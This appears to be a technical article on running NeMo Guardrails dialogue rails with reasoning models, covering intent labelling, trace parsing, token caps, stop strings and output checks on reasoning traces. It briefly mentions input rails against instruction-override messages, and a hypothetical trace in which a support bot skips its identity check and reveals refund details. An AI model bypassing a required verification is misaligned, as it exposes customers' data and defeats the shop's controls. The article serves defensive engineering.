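# Using dialogue guardrails with language models that reason before answering

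## What does a dialogue guardrail do, and what does a reasoning model change?

A guardrail, or rail, is a check or rule outside a language model that can block, change or steer what enters or leaves the model. Developers put guardrails around chatbots because they can't be sure what a large language model, a program trained on text to produce more text, will output next. Training makes some behaviour more likely, but it rarely covers the rules of a particular business, and the business usually cannot retrain the model whenever a rule changes. A guardrail is part of the application, so the developer can read and edit it.

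A dialogue guardrail steers a whole conversation along a script. It may call a language model several times for each customer message, and most of those calls need only a few words in reply. Reasoning models are trained to write out their reasoning at length before they answer, so those few words come after a long stretch of other text or a long wait. Software written for older models does not always handle this correctly.

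*NeMo Guardrails* (Rebedea, Dinu and colleagues, 2023) presented the open-source toolkit that most of the direct evidence on this clash comes from. All five authors worked at the chip maker NVIDIA, which still maintains the toolkit. Its prompts, settings and file formats are specific to it, but any program that parses a model's output can run into the same problem.

### A support bot with one firm rule

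Suppose an online shop for outdoor clothing requires its support bot to verify a customer's identity before discussing a refund. Without that rule, anyone with an order number could find out what a stranger bought and where the money went.

An input rail checks the customer's message before the model sees it. In the shop, it might mask a card number the customer pasted in, or reject a message meant to make the bot ignore its instructions. An output rail checks the model's message before the customer sees it, and might block a reply that contains abuse or someone else's address.

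Neither check is a natural home for the refund rule. "Your refund went out on Tuesday" is polite and harmless, and it may well be true. Whether the bot may send it depends on something that did or did not happen two messages earlier. A developer could pass that fact to an output rail, but some part of the system must still ask for the customer's details at the right moment, wait for them, and then return to the refund. That is the work of a dialogue rail, which steers the conversation along scripted flows. (NVIDIA spells it "dialog rail", and the 2023 paper uses the name "topical rail".)

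NVIDIA's *Architecture Overview* gives the order in which the rails run, starting with input rails. Retrieval rails then filter any documents the application has fetched for the prompt, such as passages from the shop's returns policy. Dialogue rails determine what happens next, execution rails validate the inputs and outputs of tools such as an order database, and output rails check the finished reply.

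Scripted dialogue is much older than large language models. Rebedea and colleagues compare their design with systems such as Rasa and Google's Dialogflow, in which one component sorts each message into a closed set of intents and another looks up the next state of the conversation. These systems give the designer tight control, but they take a lot of manual work and produce a rigid bot. NeMo Guardrails keeps the component that manages the dialogue but uses a language model to label messages and fill gaps in the script. Rebedea and colleagues advise developers to combine such rails with the model's existing safety training rather than rely on the rails alone.

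Developers write the scripts in Colang, a small language that mixes English with Python-like structure. Versions 1.0 and 2.x differ. In Colang 1.0 the shop's rule could look like this sketch, which follows the authentication example in NVIDIA's *Colang 1.0 Language Syntax*:

```text
define user ask about refund
  "I want my money back"
  "When will my refund arrive?"

define user provide order email
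  "It's sam@example.com"

define bot request order email
  "Which email address did you use for the order?"

define bot report refund status
  "The status of your refund is: $refund_status"

define bot decline to discuss order
  "I can't discuss this order without a matching email address."

define subflow verify identity
  if not $identity_verified
    bot request order email
    user provide order email
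    $identity_verified = execute check_order_email

define flow refund
  user ask about refund
  do verify identity
  if $identity_verified
    $refund_status = execute look_up_refund
    bot report refund status
  else
    bot decline to discuss order
```

(A real shop would want more than an email address. One check keeps the sketch short.)

The phrase `ask about refund` is a user intent, a short standard label for what a message means, which NVIDIA also calls a canonical form. The sentences under it are examples, and customers need not use those exact words. A flow starts automatically when the conversation matches its opening line, whereas a subflow runs only when another flow calls it with `do`. The two `execute` lines call Python functions that the shop's programmers supply. Variables, which start with a dollar sign, are global, so a customer who has passed the check can ask about a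 second refund without repeating it.

### One message through three model calls

Suppose a customer writes, "Can I swap the jacket for a larger size?" The script covers refunds but not exchanges, so all three stages of the toolkit's process need the language model.

An event loop runs the script. It turns the customer's message into an event, reacts to that event by producing others, and stops when no step remains. Whenever it needs the language model, it creates a rail task, which is a single model call made by the guardrail itself, with its own prompt template.

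The task `generate_user_intent` comes first. According to NVIDIA's *Colang Architecture Guide*, the toolkit searches all the example sentences in the configuration for the five closest to the new message. It compares embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a small model computes so that sentences with similar meanings get similar numbers. The default embedding model is all-MiniLM-L6-v2, as NVIDIA's *LLM Configuration* records. The five examples go into a prompt with four parts: general instructions, a sample conversation, the examples with their labels, and the current conversation, which the toolkit opens with two turns borrowed from the sample. Cut down and adapted to the shop, the prompt looks roughly like this:

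```text
(general instructions for the support bot)
(sample conversation, written in Colang)

# This is how the user talks:
user "I want my money back"
  ask about refund

user "When will my refund arrive?"
  ask about refund

# This is the current conversation:
# Choose intent from this list: ask about refund, provide order email
user "Can I swap the jacket for a larger size?"
```

The expected output is one indented line, `ask about exchange`. The toolkit allows this label even though it is not on the list. Rebedea and colleagues describe the developer's labels as guiding canonical forms without limiting them. In the tutorial in NVIDIA's *Core Colang Concepts*, the list in the greeting prompt also contains only `express greeting`, yet when the user asks for the capital of France, the model (gpt-4o-mini) returns `ask general question`, a label that occurs in the sample conversation. A model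 may also continue past the label and predict the bot's reply, but the toolkit keeps only the first line.

Now the toolkit must choose the next step. If a flow in the script matches the label, that flow decides and no model call takes place. NVIDIA arranges this with priorities. Ordinary flows have priority 1, and the built-in flow that asks the model has priority 0.9, so the model gets a turn only when the script has nothing to offer. No flow begins with `ask about exchange`. The toolkit therefore runs a second embedding search, this time over flows, puts up to five of the most relevant into a prompt and makes the call `generate_next_steps`. NVIDIA's tutorial prints no prompt for this task, so the following is only an illustration:

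```text
(general instructions and sample conversation)

# Relevant flow:
user ask about refund
bot request order email
user provide order email
bot report refund status

# Current conversation:
user ask about exchange
```

A good output would be `bot request order email for exchange`, which the model has to produce by analogy with the refund flow. Rebedea and colleagues give the example of a travel bot with a flow for bus tickets, from which the model should produce a similar flow for a customer who wants a flight. This is appealing but less reliable than a written flow, because the script enforces the identity check for refunds, while the check for exchanges depends on the model recognizing the parallel. A shop that wants the check enforced for exchanges should write a flow for them too.

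The third task, `generate_bot_message`, turns the chosen step into a sentence. If the developer had written a text for exactly that step, the toolkit would use it, or pick one at random if there were several. `request order email for exchange` is new, so it has no predefined text. The toolkit searches for the most similar bot messages, and for relevant passages if the shop has loaded a knowledge base, and adds them to a prompt. In Colang form, that prompt would end with the customer's sentence, its label, and the line `bot request order email for exchange`. The model then continues the prompt with the reply, for instance "Happy to help with that. Which email address did you use for the order?"

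NVIDIA's question about the capital of France took the same route and shows the scale of the work:

| Rail task | Time | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| `generate_user_intent` | 0.63 seconds | 546 |
| `generate_next_steps` | 0.64 seconds | 216 |
| `generate_bot_message` | 0.53 seconds | 612 |

Tokens are the word pieces that models process. Nearly all the tokens in the first two rows must belong to the prompt, since the answers are only a few words long. The calls also must run one after another, because the next step depends on the label and the reply depends on that step.

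A plain refund request needs only one model call. If the customer writes "I want my money back", the model returns `ask about refund`, the flow supplies the next step, and the script supplies the reply. The greeting in NVIDIA's tutorial also needed one call, which took 0.48 seconds and 524 tokens. The shop's rule depends on that single call, because the flow with the identity check starts only if the output matches `ask about refund`.

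### What each call takes for granted

The toolkit can work this way because the calls share certain properties. Few of these properties are stated as requirements, but they show up in the templates and default settings.

1. The answer is short and sits in a fixed place. For intent labelling that place is the first line. The output parsers that NVIDIA lists in its guide to prompt configuration are modest tools. One removes the words "User intent:" from the front of a label if they are there, and two others do the same for bot intents and bot messages.

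2. The answer has a known end point. A line break closes a label. For longer outputs a developer can set stop strings, pieces of text that make the model's server end generation as soon as they appear. "User:" would be a natural choice, since it cuts the model off before it starts to invent the customer's next message.

3. The same prompt gives nearly the same answer each time. Rebedea and colleagues set the temperature, which controls how much chance enters the choice of each token, to 0 for labelling and for the next step. Only the reply to the customer gets some variety, with a temperature of 0.7 or 1.

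4. The model generates few tokens. A label needs perhaps five and a yes-or-no verdict needs one. Developers can therefore set a low token cap, the most tokens a model may generate in one call, and lose nothing.

5. The conversation so far consists of user messages and bot messages, with their labels. The toolkit has several filters for writing this history into a prompt. One produces Colang, another produces alternating lines for user and assistant, and a third strips out the message text and leaves only intents and actions. In NVIDIA's descriptions of these filters there is no place for anything the model wrote on the way to a reply.

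The `single_call` option makes the assumption about format stricter. The model generates the label, the next step and the reply in one completion. This saves two calls, but the toolkit must then find all three in the right order in the same text.

These assumptions were sensible for the models of 2023. Rebedea and colleagues wrote their published labelling prompt for text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model that continued whatever text it received. NVIDIA still lists predefined prompts for models including gpt-3.5-turbo, GPT-4, Databricks' Dolly and Cohere's Command, none of which is a reasoning model.

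### What a reasoning model returns

The 2023 design already contains a kind of reasoning. Rebedea and colleagues describe its process as a specific form of chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes intermediate steps before its conclusion. The developer fixes these steps in advance as the user intent and the bot's next move, and software reads each one. A reasoning model adds its own steps inside every call, in free prose and at whatever length its training has made usual.

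Its output therefore consists of a reasoning trace, which is the text of the intermediate reasoning, and a final answer, which is meant for the user or the program that made the call. For the jacket message, the trace might contain a comparison of refunds and exchanges, a note that the list has no label for exchanges, and a rejection of `ask about refund`, the closest label. The final answer is still `ask about exchange`. How much trouble the trace causes depends a good deal on how it reaches the caller, which commonly happens in one of four ways.

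The simplest way to deliver a reasoning trace is inline, in the same string as the answer, with think tags around the trace. NVIDIA names DeepSeek-R1 and its own Llama 3.1 Nemotron Ultra 253B as models that can respond like this by default. The caller has to find the tags and remove the trace. Version 0.15.0 of NeMo Guardrails has settings for the opening and closing tags and for whether to remove the trace from the toolkit's internal tasks.

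In the second arrangement the server does the cutting and returns the trace in a separate field. The component responsible is a reasoning parser. NVIDIA's *Reasoning Parsing (Dynamo)* describes one in Dynamo, NVIDIA's software for serving models. Dynamo works with inference engines such as vLLM and SGLang, the programs that actually run the model. The model still produces a single stream of text. The parser looks for the boundary in the stream and places the trace in a field named `reasoning_content` and the answer in `content`. For the labelling task the result could be:

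```json
{
  "reasoning_content": "A larger size means an exchange. Nobody asked for money back, so the refund label does not fit.",
  "content": "ask about exchange"
}
```

Model families mark the boundary between reasoning and answer differently. Several use think tags. One version of Kimi K2 uses delimiters made with Unicode triangles, Google's Gemma 4 uses channel markers, and IBM's Granite 3.2 introduces the two parts with English phrases, "Here's my thought process:" and "Here's my response:". Some models write no opening tag. For DeepSeek-R1, Nemotron-3 and a number of others, Dynamo's parser treats the output as reasoning from the first token until the closing tag appears. The operator therefore has to select the parser that fits the model, because the wrong one may leave reasoning in the `content` field that the caller receives.

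A server can force an answer into a fixed format, such as a particular JSON structure, by allowing only tokens that fit a grammar. With a reasoning model, the server must not apply the grammar until the trace ends. In Dynamo, the vLLM engine's own reasoning parser determines when the grammar starts to apply, while Dynamo's parser fills the two fields. An operator who wants structured output has to configure both parsers, and their names can differ.

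A parser does not reduce how much a model reasons. Dynamo has a separate switch that turns thinking off by default, but it acts on the chat template, which turns a list of messages into the text the model receives. The model may still reason, and NVIDIA warns that Kimi K2.7 can continue to do so after a request to disable reasoning.

Some commercial providers don't return the raw trace. They may return a summary of it, usually in a separate field from the answer, or only the answer, with at most a count of the reasoning tokens. In either case, the caller waits while the model generates the full trace.

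One application can encounter more than one of these forms. Until version 0.18.0, NeMo Guardrails put the trace in front of the bot's message. With that release, NVIDIA moved it to a separate reasoning field and told developers to update any custom parsing code. Flows and prompts can now read the trace through the `bot_thinking` variable, as NVIDIA's *Guardrailing Bot Reasoning Content* explains. But the toolkit's own server puts reasoning content inline in its responses, according to NVIDIA's *Release Notes* for version 0.24.0. An application that uses this server may therefore receive the trace inside the message, even if the developer has configured a parser to separate it from the model's output.

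The four forms put pressure on different assumptions:

| The call assumes | Inline | Separate field | Summary | Hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A short answer in a fixed place | Strain: the trace comes first | Holds if the parser splits correctly | Holds if the summary has its own field | Holds |
| A known end point | Strain: a stop string can occur in the trace | Strain, for the same reason | Strain if the provider refuses stop strings | Strain if the provider refuses stop strings |
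| Near-deterministic sampling | Depends on the model's settings | Depends on the model's settings | Strain if the provider refuses a temperature | Strain if the provider refuses a temperature |
| Few generated tokens | Strain | Strain | Strain | Strain, and the caller cannot see the cause |
| A history of user and bot messages | Strain: the trace is part of the bot's message | Some strain: a new field needs a place | Some strain: a new field needs a place | Holds for the visible text |

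Dialogue guardrails work worst when the reasoning trace is inline with the answer, and returning the trace in a separate field fixes much of the problem. But a separate field doesn't prevent the call from ending too early if the server checks for stop strings in everything the model generates. The parser only separates text that the model has already generated, so a stop string in the trace can end the call before the model writes an answer.

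The reasoning trace can use up the token limit in every column, because changing how the trace is delivered does not shorten it. In NeMo Guardrails, the actions that ask a model to judge a message or the facts in it have a default limit of 1,024 tokens. NVIDIA tells users of reasoning models to set the limit explicitly, so that both the trace and the verdict fit.

With OpenAI's reasoning models, the API itself limits control over sampling and where the output ends. NVIDIA's *nemoguardrails.llm.openai_reasoning* documents code for the o1, o3 and o4 series and for GPT-5 and later. Most of these models reject requests that contain a temperature or a stop string, so the toolkit deletes both settings before it sends the request. It also renames the token cap from `max_tokens` to `max_completion_tokens`. The request then succeeds, but if a developer set the temperature to 0 for labelling, as the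 2023 paper did, that setting no longer applies, even though the output can look normal.

NVIDIA's configuration guide for version 0.15.0 lists two limits on models that return reasoning traces. Developers must write prompts for these models as lists of chat messages, and "Dialog rails are not supported." NVIDIA's *Release Notes* from the same period repeat the second limit for "advanced reasoning models". The notes for versions 0.24.0 and 0.24.1 neither repeat this limit nor announce its end.

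## Why does choosing the next step fail when the model reasons first?

NVIDIA's guide doesn't explain this limit, but the way the toolkit reads a model's output suggests several reasons. NVIDIA and its users have documented that some calls run out of tokens before the answer starts, and that OpenAI's API rejects others because of their settings. Judging from the toolkit's published interfaces, the program may also read the wrong line as the label, lose track of where the trace ends, or stop the model too soon. These last three failures are inferred from the design, and the refund-bot examples of them are invented.

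### The program reads the wrong line

Suppose a customer opens the conversation with "Where's my money? I'm sam@example.com." The right label is `ask about refund`, because that line starts the refund flow. But the message also contains an email address, so `provide order email` is a reasonable candidate. A model that returns its trace inline might write this:

```text
(opening think tag)
The message has an email address in it, so one option is
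provide order email
But the bot hasn't asked for an address yet. The customer
wants to know about a payment, so the label should be
ask about refund
(closing think tag)
ask about refund
```

The last line is correct, but the toolkit takes its answer from the top. NVIDIA's *nemoguardrails.actions.llm.utils* has separate helper functions that return the first non-empty line of a string, the first user intent in a list of strings, and the first bot intent. In this output, the first non-empty line is the opening tag. If an earlier step had removed the tags but left the trace, the label would be a sentence about an email address. A program that searched for the first known label would find `provide order email`, which the model rejected.

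All of these results can occur without raising an error. The toolkit could treat a stray sentence from the trace as a new intent, like `ask about exchange`, and ask the model to choose the next step. The identity check would then depend on the model's judgement. In the shop's script, only the refund flow calls `look_up_refund`, so without that flow the model has no refund status to reveal and at worst could invent one. If a shop puts order details in the prompt, the model could reveal them without an identity check.

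The same thing can happen one call later. When a customer wants to swap a jacket, the toolkit shows the model the refund flow as a pattern. The model's trace could easily include the line `bot report refund status` before the model decides to ask for an email address, and a helper that returns the first bot intent would pick the status message. NVIDIA's *nemoguardrails.actions.llm.generation* also lists `generate_value`, a task that fills a variable from the conversation. The shop's short script doesn't need it, but a shop might use it to extract the email address from a message. If the trace compares two addresses, the wrong one could then end up in the identity check.

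Checks with a yes-or-no answer have a similar weakness. NVIDIA's *nemoguardrails.llm.output_parsers* describes a function that looks for the words "safe", "unsafe", "yes" and "no" in a judging model's answer. A reasoning trace that weighs both sides will probably contain more than one of them. NVIDIA planned for this with Nemotron-Content-Safety-Reasoning-4B, a guard model that reasons before its verdict. The model's parsers work on text without the think tags and treat the message as harmful if they can't find a verdict.

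*NeMo Agent Toolkit failed to use OpenAI gpt-oss:20b* (Victor, 2025), a user report about a different NVIDIA product, describes what looks like a similar problem. Victor ran one of the toolkit's agents with gpt-oss, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI. Two Gemma 3 models had worked without trouble, but with gpt-oss the agent's log showed a blank where its thoughts should have been, followed by a retry message about output parsing. Victor blamed the model's thinking, which is plausible, though the log doesn't prove it.

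Since version 0.18.0, NeMo Guardrails has extracted traces automatically in `llm_call`, a function that the toolkit's rail tasks share. According to NVIDIA's *nemoguardrails.llm.call*, the aim is to handle traces the same way for every caller. If the trace is tagged correctly, the intent parser should now receive only `ask about refund`. On a recent version, then, misreading the label is mainly a risk when the toolkit can't find the trace.

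### Missing and misplaced tags

NVIDIA describes a function that searches for a pair of tags, extracts the text between them, and removes the tags. It returns nothing if it finds no tags. Models don't always write both tags. *vllm_mlx.reasoning.think_parser*, a documentation page for the model-running program vllm-mlx, distinguishes outputs with both tags, only the closing tag, or neither. The closing tag appears alone when the prompt already ends with the opening tag, so the model's output begins in the middle of its reasoning.

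If NVIDIA's function is as strict as described, a closing tag without an opening tag leaves the whole reasoning trace in the message, and the first line is again a piece of reasoning. A server-side parser that matches the model can prevent this. Some Dynamo parsers treat the output as reasoning from the first token, so they need no opening tag.

That rule can fail in the opposite direction. If the model skips its reasoning and writes `ask about refund` without the closing tag that marks the end of reasoning, the parser puts the label in the reasoning field and the toolkit receives an empty answer. This could happen if an operator turns off thinking in the model but doesn't change the parser.

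A closing tag can also come too early. A customer could type one into the chat, and if the model quoted the message in its trace, a simple parser would end the trace there and treat the rest of the reasoning as the answer. A smaller problem is that streaming can split a tag across two pieces of text, so vllm-mlx looks for tags in all the text received so far.

### A stop string inside the trace

If the shop uses "User:" as its stop string, a reasoning model can trigger it by restating the conversation, as in `The last turn is User: "Where's my money?"`. If the server checks the trace for stop strings, it ends the call at the colon, before the model writes the label.

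This failure is hard to notice because the call appears to have ended normally. NVIDIA's *Python API Reference* lists separate fields in the toolkit's response object for the answer, the reasoning, the reason generation finished, and the stop string. The finish reason is `length` if the model reached its token cap. It is usually `stop` whether the model hit a stop string or finished its answer, but the stop-string field shows which happened if the provider fills it in. An empty label next to the stop string "User:" would be strong evidence that the trace was cut short.

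Upgrading the toolkit could expose this failure. Version 0.19.0 fixed a bug that made the toolkit ignore stop strings on calls without other model parameters (NVIDIA, *Releases*, #1529). The fix is right for ordinary models, but a team using a reasoning model might have been relying on the bug without knowing it, and its labelling calls could start ending early after the upgrade.

In NVIDIA's *nemoguardrails.llm.taskmanager*, developers can give each rail task its own stop strings, token cap and output parser, and the stop strings and cap are optional. Removing the stop string from `generate_user_intent` does little harm, because the toolkit keeps only the first line of a label. The stop string matters more for replies to the customer.

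### The cap runs out before the label

Suppose a call needs 605 tokens, 600 for the reasoning trace and 5 for the label, but the token cap is 100. The server ends the call after 100 tokens, so the last 500 tokens of reasoning and the entire label are missing. If the shop raises the cap to 600, it pays for six times as much output and still gets no label. A cap of 605 works for this message but fails for the next one if its trace is 601 tokens long.

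NVIDIA documents this failure, in which the answer comes back empty with the finish reason `length` but the call "succeeds silently". The toolkit has a function, `warn_if_truncated`, that logs a warning when this happens. The problem also occurs outside NVIDIA's software. LLMBase, a company that sells access to models, tells its customers that such a call returns empty content with status 200, the web's code for success.

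The token caps in NVIDIA's defaults and examples vary widely. The last column shows the longest reasoning trace that leaves room for a 5-token label.

| Setting | Cap | Room for the trace |
|---|---|---|
| Self-checks on NeMo Platform, default | 3 | None, and the label doesn't fit either |
| Content-safety and topic checks on NeMo Platform, examples | 50 | 45 |
| Connection to a TensorRT-LLM server, default | 100 | 95 |
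| Self-checks in the toolkit, default | 1,024 | 1,019 |
| Self-checks in the toolkit, example for reasoning models | 2,048 | 2,043 |
| Self-checks on NeMo Platform, example for reasoning models | 10,000 | 9,995 |

The figures for NeMo Platform, which runs guardrails as a service, come from NVIDIA's *Configuration Structure*, and the toolkit's self-check figures come from NVIDIA's *LLM Self-Check*. A self-check asks a model for a yes-or-no verdict on a message. If the output is capped at 3 tokens, a model that reasons for even one sentence will be cut off before it gives the verdict.

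Only the TensorRT-LLM figure applies to the dialogue tasks. It is a default for the connection to the model, and NVIDIA still listed it in the guide for version 0.18.0. A task's own cap is optional, so if a developer sets none for `generate_user_intent`, the limit comes from the connection or the provider. With a TensorRT-LLM server and the default settings, the limit is 100, as in the example above.

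NVIDIA's 2026 guidance is sensible but narrow. Its advice to set an explicit cap applies only to self-checks, and developers still have to adjust the cap to the length of their model's traces. For NeMo Platform, NVIDIA recommends a dedicated safety model, or at least a main model that doesn't reason. Neither guide gives a cap for labelling intents or choosing the next step.

The omission matters because a label, unlike a yes-or-no check, can't fail safely. With the default parser, the checks on user and bot messages treat an empty answer as unsafe and block the message. In the fact check, "yes" means that the facts support the reply, the reverse of its meaning in the other checks, so the toolkit inverts the result of the usual parser. An empty answer would then count as a pass, so NVIDIA makes the fact check return a score of 0.0 when the answer is missing.

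It is less obvious how to handle an empty label, but the shop would do better to write its own fallback, such as a fixed request to rephrase the question. Blocking every message without a label would make the bot useless whenever traces run long. If the bot carries on without a label, the refund flow doesn't start, and the customer may get a reply without an identity check.

If the trace is inline, even the warning may not appear. `warn_if_truncated` checks for a call with no visible content, but the cut-off output contains an opening tag and 100 tokens of reasoning, with no closing tag. The intent parser might then take the first line of the unfinished trace as the label.

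Providers also treat small token caps differently. LLMBase skips thinking if the cap is below 16 tokens, and may reduce the reasoning effort when a larger cap still leaves too little room. The same configuration file, with a self-check capped at 3 tokens, could therefore work on LLMBase and block every message on another provider.

These failures leave different signs in the response:

| Failure | Answer field | Finish reason | Basis |
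|---|---|---|---|
| Toolkit doesn't find the trace | Trace, then label | `stop` | Inferred |
| Parser puts the label with the reasoning | Empty | `stop` | Inferred |
| Stop string in a trace with its own field | Empty | `stop` | Inferred |
| Stop string in an inline trace | Part of the trace | `stop` | Inferred |
| Cap runs out, trace in its own field | Empty | `length` | Documented by NVIDIA |
| Cap runs out, inline trace | Part of the trace | `length` | Inferred |

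A developer who watches only for `length` will miss most of them. It would be safer to compare every label with the list in the script and log any that don't match, though some will be legitimate new intents like `ask about exchange`.

### Settings that OpenAI's API rejects

The best-documented failure is also the easiest to notice, because the call returns an error. In a GitHub issue titled *bug: BadRequestError as gpt-5 only supports temperature=1* (#1512), the user kevin-yauris described a configuration whose only entry set gpt-5-mini as the main model. OpenAI's API returned error 400 because the request set the temperature to 0.001 and the model accepts only the default value of 1.

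The toolkit's rail tasks set that temperature to get nearly the same label every time. A less extreme value would not have helped. In *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a user reports that gpt-5-nano returned the same error at a temperature of 0.1, the lowest that NVIDIA sets by default on NeMo Platform.

In January 2026, NVIDIA merged a fix that drops the temperature for these models (#1526), and released it in version 0.20.0. For version 0.22.0, released in May 2026, NVIDIA first dropped stop strings for OpenAI's reasoning models (#1811), then combined the removal of temperature and stop strings with the renaming of the token cap (#1837). Until then, the toolkit had connected to OpenAI's models through LangChain, a widely used library for connecting programs to models. Version 0.22.0 added the toolkit's own client as a second route. NVIDIA explains that both routes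 share one function so that they don't end up removing different settings.

The requests now succeed, but the developer loses some control over the label. Temperature changes the odds between possible next tokens:

```text
odds at temperature T = (odds at temperature 1) ^ (1 / T)
```

Suppose the model is about to write either `ask about refund`, which is correct, or `provide order email`, and at temperature 1 the odds are 4 to 1 in favour of the refund label. One in five such messages then gets the wrong label. At temperature 0.1 the odds rise to 4 to the power of 10, or about a million to one, and at 0.001 the wrong label is practically impossible. This invented example shows why the toolkit's designers wanted a low temperature for labelling and why removing that setting matters in practice.

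With a reasoning model, there is also randomness before the label is written. The model samples all 600 tokens of the trace at temperature 1, so two traces for the same message can lead to different labels. But a model that has reasoned well may be almost certain of the label by the time it writes it. Reasoning could therefore make labels more or less consistent than a single low-temperature guess. To find out which, a shop would have to send the same messages many times and count how often the labels differ.

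Turning off reasoning does not necessarily let developers set the temperature. According to Braintrust, which makes tools for managing prompts, GPT-5.1 and later models accept a temperature when the reasoning effort is "none". But NVIDIA's function identifies reasoning models by name, from GPT-5 onwards, and its documentation lists no exception for the effort setting, so the function appears to delete the temperature even from requests that OpenAI would accept. The function keeps `top_p`, which limits the model to the most probable tokens, because some of these models accept it. A low `top_p` could therefore restore some consistency where the API allows it.

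Losing the stop strings matters mainly for replies, where the customer could see extra text. Chat models usually end their turn without stop strings, so the risk is smaller than it was with the completion models of 2023.

Renaming the token cap parameter makes the API accept it but doesn't change its value. If the cap was set to 100 for short labels, the model can use all 100 tokens on reasoning and have none left for the label. The fix may therefore replace an error message with an empty label, which is harder to spot.

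### Did NVIDIA lift the ban?

According to NVIDIA's *Releases*, version 0.13.0 of the toolkit added support for models with reasoning traces (#996), along with default think tags. Another change in that version ensured that the output of every model call went through the toolkit's parsing function (#1047), which some output had evidently bypassed before.

The ban on dialogue rails followed in version 0.14.0, in 2025. NVIDIA stated in the release notes that dialogue rails were not supported with advanced reasoning models, and the validation in #1137 enforced a similar restriction. According to its title, the validation was meant to "forbid dialog rails with reasoning traces". Since this wording refers to a model's output rather than the kind of model, it isn't clear whether a configuration could pass the check if the toolkit removed the traces first.

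NVIDIA made one exception in the same version, allowing reasoning traces when the developer had switched on `embeddings_only` (#1170). With this setting, the toolkit uses the label of the closest example sentence as the intent instead of calling the model. The exception is consistent with misread labels being a large part of the problem, but doesn't prove it. The toolkit can still call the model for the next step and the reply, so those calls can still run into the same problem.

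The guide for version 0.15.0 still contained the ban. It also required prompts to be lists of chat messages, which is easier to explain. In NVIDIA's example, the system message "detailed thinking on" turns on a Nemotron model's reasoning, and a plain string has no separate place for a system message.

Version 0.18.0 replaced this arrangement on 6 November 2025. NVIDIA deprecated the settings for removing traces because the toolkit now extracts them automatically. It passes each trace on as a `BotThinking` event before the bot's message, and a fallback handles models that still write think tags into the text. Pouyanpi and Choi rewrote the guide in a commit titled *docs: update LLM reasoning traces config guidance* (#1483). In the commit description, they listed the deprecated settings, a warning about breaking changes, new examples and the removal of outdated ones, but did not mention dialogue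 rails. However, the rewritten guide no longer includes the sentence that ruled out dialogue rails or the sentence about chat messages.

That could mean that NVIDIA had lifted the ban, or that the list of limits disappeared along with the settings it belonged to. The first explanation is plausible because, in the new design, a well-formed trace should no longer reach the intent parser. But engineers would normally announce that they had made a forbidden combination work, and NVIDIA's release notes contain no such announcement.

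Later versions fixed related problems but did not settle this one. Version 0.20.0 fixed a bug that leaked a reasoning trace from one model call to another (#1582). A dialogue rail can make three calls for one message, so such a leak could easily cause problems there, but the entry for the fix doesn't name the affected rails. Version 0.22.0 was announced with reasoning-model support for IORails, the faster of the toolkit's two engines. IORails runs only input, output and tool rails, so this support doesn't affect scripted conversations.

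NVIDIA's current feature list, *Engine Feature Support*, comes closest to an answer. It marks both dialogue rails and reasoning-trace handling as supported for LLMRails, the engine that runs the flows, but the marks are in separate tables, and NVIDIA doesn't state that the two features work together. The marks are weaker evidence than they look, because the same page has a separate row for another combination, streaming metadata with streaming output rails, which works only in part. It has no such row for dialogue rails with a reasoning model.

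The tests that NVIDIA mentions don't run a dialogue flow with a model that reasons, either. One sends requests to OpenAI's API to find out which settings it rejects, and another checks that the shared call function doesn't depend on Colang. NVIDIA's repository may contain more relevant tests.

NVIDIA has therefore stopped describing the combination as unsupported, but it hasn't documented that it works. A developer can partly check by loading a configuration with both features, which the old validation should reject if it is still in the code. Even if the configuration loads, "Where's my money? I'm sam@example.com" may not reliably start the refund flow.

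## Should output checks read the reasoning as well as the answer?

Suppose a customer writes, "The zip on my jacket broke. Do you refund that, or do I have to sue you?" The shop doesn't want its bot to discuss legal action, and an output rail blocks any reply that does. The script has no flow for questions about the returns policy, so the model writes the reply itself, with its trace inline:

```text
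(opening think tag)
The customer mentions suing us. I must not give legal advice or
guess how a lawsuit would end. I can answer the other half. The
policy covers broken zips for a year.
(closing think tag)
Yes, we refund broken zips for a year after purchase. Would you
like to start a return?
```

The answer is correct and obeys the shop's rule. But if the output rail receives the whole string, including the reasoning, it finds "suing", "legal advice" and "lawsuit", and the customer gets a refusal. A model that checks the rule in its reasoning is more likely to trigger this rail than one that doesn't, because checking the rule usually involves naming the forbidden topic.

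NVIDIA reported in its *Configuration Guide* in 2025 that reasoning traces and their tags can trigger output rails even when the response is safe. It doesn't give a rate, so it's hard to know how often this happens.

### Three ways to check

The simplest solution is to remove the trace and check only the answer. The reply about the zip then passes.

But the trace sometimes contains the only sign that an answer is wrong. Suppose the shop puts order details in the prompt, and the model replies, "Your refund went out on Tuesday." If its trace includes "She hasn't given an email address, but she sounds genuine", the bot has skipped the identity check. The answer would look the same if the bot had done the check.

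A second option is to run the ordinary output checks on the trace as if it were an answer. This can catch a home address that appears only in the reasoning, but it also blocks the reply about the zip. It misses a lot of harmful reasoning too, as Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Shield*, found in a pilot study. They put questions from four safety datasets to four commercial reasoning models, and three experts labelled 800 answers and 800 traces, about half of them unsafe. The researchers then ran six existing moderation tools on both sets and scored them with F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged items that are unsafe) with recall (the share of unsafe items that the tool flags):

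```text
F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)
```

In the published results, every tool scored lower on traces than on answers for each of the three models. On outputs from Claude Sonnet 3.7, the guard models Llama Guard 4, from Meta, and WildGuard scored 45.3% and 53.9% on answers, but 23.0% and 21.4% on traces. Some drops were tiny, such as Llama Guard 3's from 29.7% to 29.5% on Gemini 2.5 Flash.

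Li and colleagues suggest that a safe conclusion can cause these tools to miss unsafe steps before it. Length also makes risks harder to find, but it can't be the whole explanation, because the tools caught only 4% to 36% of the unsafe traces even among Claude's shortest, which had up to 128 tokens. Claude often framed harmful requests as medical or workplace-safety education while keeping details that someone could misuse.

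Cutting the trace into pieces helps. In another test, Li and colleagues split 200 traces into windows of 100 tokens and counted a trace as unsafe if a tool flagged any window. Llama Guard 4 rose from 50.7% to 76.7%, and WildGuard from 63.9% to 85.3%. The catch is that each window is another chance for a false alarm. If a tool wrongly flags 2% of safe windows, independently of each other, a safe trace of 600 tokens has six windows and an 11% chance of a false block:

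```text
1 - 0.98^6 = 0.11
```

The third option is to give a judging model both the answer and the reasoning, under separate labels. NVIDIA's example prompt for this has one line for the bot's message and another for its reasoning. The judge can then treat the legal terms as part of the model's reasoning, which the customer won't read.

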